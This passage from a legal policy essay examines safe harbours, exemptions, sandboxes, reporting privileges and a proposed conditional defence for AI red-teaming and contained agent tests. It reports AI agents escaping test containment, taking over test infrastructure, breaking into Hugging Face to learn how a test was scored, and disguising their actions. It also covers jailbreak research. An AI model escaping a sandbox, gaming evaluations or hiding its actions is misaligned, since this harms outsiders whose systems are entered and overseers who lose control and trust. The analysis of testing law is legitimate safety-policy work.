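The public accounts do not settle who is right. If OpenAI's account is correct, the case is about confidentiality, and employees can still speak to evaluators through approved channels. If the researchers' account is correct, an employee could lose a job for doing assigned safety work. In either case, staff at other developers might now ask for written permission before sharing a worrying result, which would slow evaluations. The three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement about safety. Such a chilling effect would come from an employer's discipline rather than the risk of liability for a test.

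### Separating legal fear from other causes

A tester who cancels an evaluation may be worried about a lawsuit, an accident, the cost, bad publicity or a rival's release date. These causes should leave different traces:

| Main cause | What should bring the test back | What else should change |
|---|---|---|
| Legal fear | A promise not to sue, or to cover the tester's legal costs, even with the same containment | Staff write less down and send more findings through lawyers |
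| Security | Better containment, even with no legal promise | Staff keep more logs and watch runs more closely |
| Cost | Money, staff or computing power | The cheapest tests survive, however useful they are |
| Reputation | An agreement to keep results confidential | Internal tests continue, but the company publishes less |
| Competition | Rivals accepting the same delay | Tests become shorter just before a release |

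The 2026 pauses look most like a response to a security problem. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI stopped their riskiest work first, resumed much of it after improving containment or monitoring, and generally watched their agents more closely. Competition does not explain them well, since OpenAI accepted what it called "great cost and delays to frontier research".

Legal risk may still have contributed, because a company that expects a negligence claim also has reason to improve its containment and monitoring. The law would then have made tests safer, and an outsider would see the same changes. Internal records could help separate the two explanations. The most useful would be a list of every test staff proposed, showing which ones the company cancelled and the reason recorded at the time. Dated drafts of evaluators' contracts and quotes from insurers would show whether legal terms became stricter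 before or after the testing changed.

For outside researchers, an experiment would work better than another survey. Suppose a developer recruits 400 researchers who want to test its chatbot and randomly divides them into four equal groups. One group gets no promise, one gets a promise that the company will not sue, one gets a promise that it will not close their accounts, and one gets both. The developer then counts how many in each group actually run the test. These results are invented:

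| | No promise about accounts | Promise not to close accounts |
|---|---|---|
| **No promise about lawsuits** | 40% run the test | 62% run the test |
| **Promise not to sue** | 44% run the test | 66% run the test |

If an experiment found that a promise not to ban researchers' accounts raised testing by 22 percentage points and a promise not to sue raised it by only 4, bans would be the main deterrent. With 200 people in each group, the margin of error would be about 10 points either way, so the experiment could detect the effect of bans but could not distinguish the effect of lawsuits from zero. Detecting a 4-point effect reliably would take several thousand researchers, which may be more than any one developer could recruit.

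## Designs for legally protected testing

Anna Weir, the doctoral student who lost her account for jailbreaking a chatbot, needs protection mainly from the company that runs the chatbot. The engineer whose agent escaped into Marlow Freight's server needs protection from prosecutors and from Marlow, which never agreed to take part in a test. One design rarely covers both, because a company can waive only its own legal claims and a prosecutor cannot waive those of a victim.

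| Design | Who grants it | Main conditions | Whom it restrains | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company promise | The AI company | Good faith, private reporting of flaws, no harm to users | That company | Claims by outsiders, illegal content |
| Exemption for security research | A legislature | Looking for flaws, doing no more than necessary, reporting quickly | Prosecutors | Tests with other aims, claims for compensation |
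| Licence to test | A minister or agency | Official approval and agreed safeguards | Prosecutors | Everyone without a licence |
| Supervised sandbox | A regulator | Following an agreed plan and the regulator's guidance | Regulators that impose fines | Claims by injured outsiders, hacking charges |
| Protected report | A legislature or regulator | Prompt reporting to an approved body | Regulators or plaintiffs, depending on the scheme | The underlying facts |
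| Conditional defence | A legislature | Isolation, monitoring, notice and compensation | Prosecutors and plaintiffs | The cost of compensating victims |

The last row describes a hypothetical law. The others exist in some form, though several come from software security, aviation or medicine.

### Promises by AI companies

The 2024 proposal by Longpre and colleagues has a legal part and a technical part. In the legal part, a company promises not to sue or threaten researchers who follow its disclosure policy. The company also waives any conflicting terms of service, gives up section 1201 claims and treats the research as "authorized" under the CFAA. If someone else sues the researcher, the company says the research was done in good faith.

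In return, researchers test only the systems the company has listed and report flaws promptly. They keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If they come across other people's data, they must stop, report it and delete their copies. Weir could meet these conditions without changing her study much, although she might have to delay publication by three months.

Longpre and colleagues describe this as protection against civil claims only. The promise to treat research as authorised may also help protect against criminal charges, because a prosecutor would struggle to prove that Weir had hacked a system whose owner had invited her to test it.

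The proposal would also stop companies from deciding alone who acted in good faith. In early 2024, Anthropic and Meta had safe harbours for security research but reserved "final and sole discretion" on that question, so a researcher with embarrassing results could not rely on the protection. Under the proposal, researchers would have to justify their conduct in court if a dispute got that far.

The technical part covers account bans, which worried AI researchers more than lawsuits did. The company would try not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research and would restore any suspended by mistake. To verify that users are researchers, it could let universities or nonprofits approve projects. Each institution would have its own access keys and be responsible for any misuse of them. Meta already used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for access to its social media data. But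 a company could choose only institutions friendly to it, so Longpre and colleagues offer an open appeals process as an alternative. Appeals would help students less, because a student could lose a term's work while waiting for a decision.

In a 2025 follow-up, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre and a larger group of researchers proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes that accept more than security bugs, and a centre to pass reports to every affected company. The centre matters because one jailbreak often works on several models. A researcher who reports it to one developer has no protection from the other developers whose models she tested.

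In January, the bug-reporting company HackerOne (2026) turned similar ideas into a template called the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, to take no legal action over it, to waive restrictive terms to a limited extent, and to support researchers against claims by others. The commitment covers only systems the company owns or controls. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal officer, told CyberScoop that the framework builds on the Justice Department's 2022 policy and on HackerOne's earlier safe harbour for security research.

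Under that earlier document, companies and researchers who disagree about good faith should consult common security research practice, HackerOne's preferred standard. Practice in AI research is less settled. Longpre and colleagues found that testers disagreed about whether to warn a company before publishing, and even whether to publish prompts at all.

#### Which developers have adopted one

Developers have only partly adopted these protections. OpenAI widened its safe harbour to include "academic model safety research" after seeing an early draft of the 2024 proposal, although Longpre and colleagues thought the scope was still unclear. A year later, Stanford HAI reviewed seven leading developers and found that none gave comprehensive protection. IBM (2025) published a safe harbour that February, but it covers only testing for security flaws, which would exclude Weir's study of racist output.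 There is no clear public sign that a leading AI developer has adopted HackerOne's new framework.

Companies have been more willing to authorise researchers they select. Since 2024, Anthropic has paid invited testers through HackerOne to look for jailbreaks. In 2025, OpenAI offered a similar bounty for defeating its biology safeguards and required participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Participants in such programmes have little to fear from the company, but the company chooses what they test and can control what the public learns.

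American legislatures have not provided legal protection for AI red-teaming. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre pointed out in a June 2024 policy memo, *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, that Congress encouraged companies to protect security research but not AI safety research. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) reviewed ten state bills on frontier AI and found that none had a safe harbour for security research that uses AI. The bills regulate developers. One from Michigan would require them to plan for cyberattacks "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model", and Disclose.io expects this kind of language to affect researchers who use such models to look for flaws.

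A company's promise not to take legal action against testers covers only its own systems. Suppose Weir tests a chatbot that can use the web, and it posts harassment it has written on a real forum. The AI company can agree not to pursue her over the prompt, but the forum's operator and the person harassed can still bring their own claims.

### Exemptions for security research

A legislature can bind prosecutors, which no company can do. Portugal did so with Decree-Law 125/2025, which added an exemption to its cybercrime law. The decree-law took effect on 3 April 2026, according to the law firm Garrigues. Belgium has had an exemption since 2023 and tightened its deadlines in 2024. The UK has promised a defence but not enacted it.

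| | Portugal | Belgium | UK plan reported in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Anyone | Anyone | British nationals with a professional accreditation |
| Purpose | Solely to find flaws the researcher did not create and to improve security | No intent to defraud or harm | Scanning systems that face the internet |
| Limits | No more than necessary; no disruption, changed data, stolen passwords, phishing or malware | No more than necessary and proportionate to confirm the flaw | Stop as soon as a flaw appears |
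| Reporting | Immediately, to the system's owner and the national cybersecurity centre | First notice within 24 hours and a full report within 72, to the owner and the national centre | No rule reported |
| Other conditions | No gain beyond normal pay; delete data within ten days of the repair | No publication without the national centre's consent | The accredited person must do the test personally |

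ThaiCERT's *Portugal amends cybercrime law, allowing security researchers to legally test systems* (2025) describes the Portuguese rule as a legal safe harbour for acts that were previously offences, such as unauthorised access. Researchers do not need the owner's permission, but they must report what they find to the national centre, so the owner cannot simply suppress the report. Hackread's *New Portuguese Law Shields Ethical Hackers from Prosecution* also stresses this duty.

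#### The British plan

Security minister Dan Jarvis promised in December 2025 that a defence would protect researchers "as long as they meet certain safeguards", according to CyberUp Campaign's *Security Minister* (2025). The following May, the government announced in the King's Speech that it would reform the Computer Misuse Act as part of a National Security Bill. People briefed on the plan described the safeguards as severe, according to The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*.

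Only about 300 people, around 0.4% of those working in the industry, hold the accreditation that the Home Office's proposals would require. The proposals would cover scanning, which commercial services already carry out continuously from outside Britain. Researchers would have to stop before confirming that a flaw was real, although owners often ignore reports without proof. The Home Office says it is still refining the proposals, so the final text may be less restrictive.

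It is also unlikely to arrive soon. Police expect another part of the same reforms, orders restricting suspected cybercriminals, in late 2027 or early 2028, according to *Police Chiefs Cite TfL Hack in Push for Cybercrime Risk Orders* (Poireault, 2026). The CyberUp Campaign had backed a much broader amendment to an earlier bill. That amendment would have protected actions that were necessary to detect or prevent crime or were justified in the public interest.

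British researchers rely on goodwill. One told The Record that they had admitted to a senior police officer that they entered a criminal's network during an investigation. The officer told them not to worry, because prosecutors would consider the public interest. The Home Office invites reports of flaws in its systems through HackerOne, but people who follow its rules could still face prosecution, according to Digital Watch's *UK Home Office's new vulnerability reporting policy creates legal risks*.

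The government worries that a broad defence would give criminals legal cover. Industry groups reply that Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States have looser rules and none has reported trouble prosecuting hackers. This is reasonable evidence against the government's worry, although the Portuguese and Belgian conditions are strict enough to exclude most criminals.

#### Could an autonomous agent meet the conditions?

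If a tester in Lisbon deliberately points an agent at a local company's website to look for flaws, the exemption could cover the test as long as the tester reports what the agent finds and stops it from using forbidden techniques, such as stealing a password. A line in the prompt may not be enough to stop the agent, so the tester has to make sure it can't use those techniques, for example by blocking certain commands or approving each step.

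The test would fail Portugal's purpose condition if the tester mainly wanted to measure the agent's ability, because the law requires finding flaws to be the sole aim. Belgium's condition is easier to meet, since a tester measuring an agent has no intent to harm anyone. Belgium's 24-hour deadline could still be a problem, because the law does not clearly settle whether the tester discovers a flaw when the agent finds it or when a person reads about it. If an agent finds a flaw early on Saturday and nobody reads the log until Monday, the deadline may already have passed.

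Under the reported British plan, an accredited professional would have to test personally and could not direct others to do it. The Record found that officials had not addressed whether an agent's work would count. Taken literally, the requirement to test personally would exclude it.

An escaped agent fits all three schemes badly. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to learn how a test was scored, not to improve anyone's security. But an engineer who did not know about the escape would usually have a defence to a hacking charge even without these exemptions. The exemptions help people who meant to enter a system for a good reason, and do little about the civil claims that an accidental escape is more likely to produce.

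### Licences to test for illegal images

Some tests are illegal however carefully the tester contains them. In the UK, it is a crime to make an indecent photograph of a child, and the law treats realistic AI images the same way. A developer therefore cannot legally check whether its image generator will produce such images by prompting it to make one. The developer can check the training data, or test separately whether the model depicts children and whether it produces sexual images, but neither method shows whether a determined user could get the model to combine these capabilities.

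In November 2025, the UK government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether models can produce child sexual abuse images. It would also cover testing for extreme pornography and intimate images made without the subject's consent. The government also said it would ask experts to design safeguards for storing the material and for the welfare of the people who have to look at it.

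The bill has passed, but the scheme cannot operate until ministers make regulations, and there is no clear sign that they have done so or authorised anyone. An organisation without an authorisation covering its particular test should assume that the ordinary offences apply.

Longpre and colleagues had recommended something similar in 2024, because a company's promise cannot make criminal content lawful. The British approach suits this problem well because the state can permit conduct that it made a crime, and a small number of testers can do the work on isolated machines. Its weakness is that ministers choose the testers, so a researcher who wants to examine a product that an authorised developer has already declared safe may find it hard to get a licence.

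Licensing would work less well for hacking tests on the open internet. A minister could excuse a tester from prosecution, but the server the agent enters belongs to somebody else. A licence could reasonably cover a test such as AISI's in July 2026 if it required an independent reviewer to agree that the open connection was necessary and made the tester responsible for any damage, but it should not permit attacks on other people's systems.

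### Supervised testing in the EU

The EU AI Act also separates public penalties from private claims. Under Article 57, each member state must set up a *regulatory sandbox*, a programme in which a company develops and tests an AI system under a regulator's supervision before selling it. The original deadline was 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone it to 2027.

A company enters an AI Act regulatory sandbox with a plan agreed with the regulator. If it keeps to the plan and follows the regulator's guidance in good faith, authorities cannot fine it for breaking the AI Act during the tests. This protection can extend to fines under other laws, such as data protection law, if the authority responsible for that law also helped supervise the tests and gave guidance. The regulator can suspend the testing if it finds a serious risk that the company cannot reduce.

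The company remains liable for any damage its experiments cause to outsiders. If a supervised agent broke into Marlow's server, Marlow could sue under national law as though there had been no sandbox. A prosecutor could still bring a hacking charge, because the exemption covers only administrative fines. Following the plan might help the company show that it had taken reasonable care, but the Act does not require a court to accept that.

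This division is sensible for a regulator, which gives up only its own penalties, but it offers frontier developers rather little. The sandboxes are meant mainly to help companies, especially small ones, bring compliant products to market. A developer that wants to run a dangerous hacking exercise worries more about an escape than about a fine for incomplete paperwork, and in the sandbox it would still have to pay for all the damage an escape caused.

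A company leaving a sandbox receives a useful report of what it did and learned. The public can read the report only if both the company and the regulator agree. This protects trade secrets, but a plaintiff may still ask a court to order the report's disclosure. Britain also plans a sandbox for testing AI products in real-world conditions, under a Regulating for Growth Bill described in SCL's *King’s Speech 2026* (2026).

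### Protecting reports of failures

Another approach protects what people report about an accident without changing who is liable for it. The oldest successful example is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects accounts of mistakes and near misses from American pilots, air traffic controllers and others. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began the programme in 1975. It handed the collection of reports to NASA the next year because pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences.

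NASA removes the reporter's identity before sharing what it has learned. The FAA may not use the reports to punish anyone unless they involve an accident or crime. A pilot who breaks a rule by mistake can also avoid a fine or suspension by reporting it within ten days, if there was no accident or crime and the pilot had no violations in the previous five years. The FAA can still record the violation.

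The warnings at OpenAI in May and June 2026 fit this model well, because they came before anyone outside is known to have been harmed. A confidential report about the package service could have prompted Anthropic or AISI to check similar services. The break-in at Hugging Face would not have qualified, because by then there had been something like an accident.

American law also keeps the conclusions of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, out of lawsuits for damages. The facts its investigators gather can still be used as evidence. A similar rule for AI might make companies more willing to let METR examine an incident. It would not have affected LASST's case against OpenAI, which quotes METR heavily, because LASST seeks a court order rather than damages.

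#### The Patient Safety Act

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 gives American hospitals stronger protection. A hospital can send its analysis of a mistake to an approved *patient safety organisation*, which studies reports from many hospitals. Patients who sue in federal or state court generally cannot obtain that analysis, and regulators usually cannot either. The original medical records stay available, so an injured patient can still find out what the surgeon did.

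A 2019 study by the inspector general of the US health department found that 59% of general hospitals worked with one of these organisations, and that most participants thought the feedback had helped prevent further harm. The study does not show that the legal privilege caused hospitals to report more, and the weak results from state laws that kept environmental audits secret are a reason to be cautious about assuming it did.

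Courts have also disputed the limits of the privilege. In 2017, Florida's Supreme Court held that a hospital could not use the Act to withhold records of medical errors that state law required it to keep. A similar limit would be important for AI because California already requires developers to report certain incidents, and a developer should not be able to hide a compulsory report by sending a copy to a safety organisation.

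Ruth Hale's lawsuit shows how such a privilege would work for AI. Hale should still get the red team's March report, which resembles an original record because the developer needed it to decide whether to release the chatbot. If staff later wrote a candid account for an approved body, explaining why the filter had failed, that account could be privileged. Hale could prove her case without it, and other developers could learn from it.

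Extending the shield to the March report would remove most of the deterrent to testing that comes from the use of results in court. But it would also let a developer learn of a danger, release the product, and withhold the best evidence of its knowledge from the people the product harmed. The narrower shield is better, even though it does less to encourage the first test.

Britain may soon have a reporting duty with no such protection. AI minister Kanishka Narayan said in October that changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would cover serious AI incidents and near misses (Muncaster, 2026, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). The government tabled an amendment on 19 October but left the detail to later regulations and consultation (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). Muncaster mentions no limit on how a court or regulator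 could use the reports. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks, quoted in the same article, argues that a reporting rule also needs monitoring of agents while they run, because companies have taken months to notice some break-ins.

### A conditional defence for contained agent tests

All of these designs leave a careful tester's legal position unclear after an agent escapes, but a conditional defence could make it clear. Ohio has had such a defence for ordinary data breaches since 2018. A company sued in tort for failing to prevent a breach can use it if the company followed a recognised security standard. Connecticut's 2021 law is narrower and removes only punitive damages, so customers can still recover their losses.

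For AI, a legislature could protect a tester from prosecution, civil penalties and punitive damages over an escape if it proved that it had met four conditions:

- *Isolation.* Someone outside the test team tried to get out of the environment before the run, and again after any earlier escape.
- *Monitoring.* A person or automated system watched the run live and could stop it without asking permission.
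- *Notice.* The tester warned affected outsiders and a public authority within 72 hours of discovering the escape.
- *Compensation.* The tester paid outsiders' proven losses, including clean-up costs, without requiring them to show carelessness.

The tester should have the burden of proof because it holds the logs, and it would lose the defence if they were incomplete. That would give it a reason to keep copies where the agents can't alter them. Such copies would have been useful at OpenAI, where some agents disguised their actions.

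#### Applying it to the Hugging Face break-in

| Condition | What the public record shows | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | OpenAI closed the routes it knew about, restarted on 7 July, and agents got out the next day | Doubtful |
| Monitoring | Nobody at OpenAI detected the attack while it was happening | Not met |
| Notice | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day it found the company's credentials | Met, if the time runs from actual discovery |
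| Compensation | No settlement is public | Unknown |

OpenAI would therefore lose the defence and be subject to the ordinary law. That seems right, because the company had recently seen agents take over part of its test infrastructure. The monitoring condition matters most here, because a tester that met it might have stopped the agents before the break-in and never needed the defence.

The effect of the notice condition depends on when the 72 hours start. If they start when a reasonable monitor would have noticed, OpenAI was probably about a week late. If they start at actual discovery, a tester that monitors poorly gets more time. The live monitoring condition partly solves this problem, because a tester that fails to monitor loses the defence anyway.

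Now suppose an independent team has checked the repaired network, but the agents escape through a flaw nobody knew about. A monitor detects them entering Hugging Face's systems and stops the run within 30 minutes. OpenAI calls Hugging Face that evening and pays it $400,000 for its investigation. The defence would apply. Hugging Face would also be better off than under present negligence law, which may give it nothing for a purely financial loss.

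Anthropic's incidents would probably fail the isolation condition, because a simple check would have found the open connection. AISI's July test would also fail, because the institute left the connection open on purpose. A test that needs the real internet cannot meet this condition, so it would require advance approval, perhaps through a licence.

The defence would also have to cover training, or lawyers would argue about whether each run was training or testing. The conditions could apply to any contained run of an unreleased agent, whatever the run's purpose.

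#### Weaker care

Critics of immunity argue that people take less care when somebody else pays for their mistakes. *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*, from the American privacy group EPIC, objects to a Senate proposal to limit technology companies' liability as AI increases the threat to data. Unconditional immunity does reduce care, but attaching conditions to it can change that.

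Suppose good containment costs a tester $3 million and reduces the chance of an escape from 5% to 1%. An escape costs outsiders $100 million. A tester without a defence must pay those losses plus another $50 million in penalties, punitive damages and legal fees. The amounts in the table are in millions of dollars:

| Rule | Tester's expected cost with containment | Tester's expected cost without it | Expected loss left with outsiders |
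|---|---|---|---|
| Full immunity | 3.0 | 0 | 5.0 |
| Conditional defence, no compensation | 3.0 | 7.5 | 1.0 |
| Conditional defence, with compensation | 4.0 | 7.5 | 0 |

A tester with full immunity saves $3 million by skipping containment, and outsiders bear the whole risk. Under either conditional defence, the tester pays for containment because a careless escape would cost it more than the containment does.

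These figures assume that a careless tester always pays after an escape. If victims could make it pay only one time in three, skipping containment would cost it $2.5 million on average, less than containment itself, so it would skip containment even if the law offered a defence. A conditional defence therefore works only if testers who fail its conditions face real liability, which is doubtful while negligence law rarely covers stolen data and clean-up costs.

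Testers may also do no more than the listed conditions require, because once they qualify for protection, they gain less from taking extra precautions. This holds even if their latest agent is much better at escaping than the one the drafters had in mind. Requiring someone to attack the test environment before each run helps, because that check gets harder to pass as agents improve, whereas a rule that only named a type of firewall would soon be out of date.

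#### Costs for strangers

The people whose servers an agent enters get no direct benefit from the test and had no say in it. Compensating them would partly address this objection, but only if the tester can pay. A small evaluator would need insurance or an indemnity from the developer before the run started, and the defence could require proof of either.

Money also cannot undo every loss. If an agent reads employees' names, birth dates and addresses, each person loses privacy even though their financial loss may be close to zero. The law could set a fixed payment for each exposed record, since testers would otherwise have little reason to worry about the harms that are hardest to price.

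Careful testers might also object. A tester that took every reasonable precaution may owe nothing under negligence law, so after a $100 million escape it would be unlikely to volunteer to pay in order to use the defence. A legislature could avoid this by making compensation compulsory for harm from any agent test and using the conditions only to decide whether the tester also faces punishment. In effect, testers would be strictly liable for victims' losses, and those that met the conditions would be protected from anything further.

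Strict liability can discourage tests whose benefits go mostly to other people. American vaccine law offers a way to share the cost. By the mid-1980s, lawsuits had driven several manufacturers out of the market, and in 1986 Congress created a fund that pays injured patients without proof of fault. A small tax on each dose finances the fund, and patients must generally claim from it before they can sue a manufacturer. A similar levy on large AI developers could cover losses above a fixed amount if the tester had met all the conditions. The tester would still pay the first part of every claim, so it would still have a reason to prevent small escapes.

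The comparison with vaccines is imperfect, because a regulator approves each vaccine before anyone receives it and most patients benefit from vaccination. A fund for AI tests would need a way to check that the tests were worth running. Otherwise, developers would pay for accidents in a competitor's needless tests.

Even a well-drafted defence would have gaps. Only Congress could make it apply to both the CFAA and state-law claims, and a German court would not have to follow it if the agent had entered a German website. It also should not cover false statements about safety, which California accuses OpenAI of making, because good containment would not make a misleading statement accurate.
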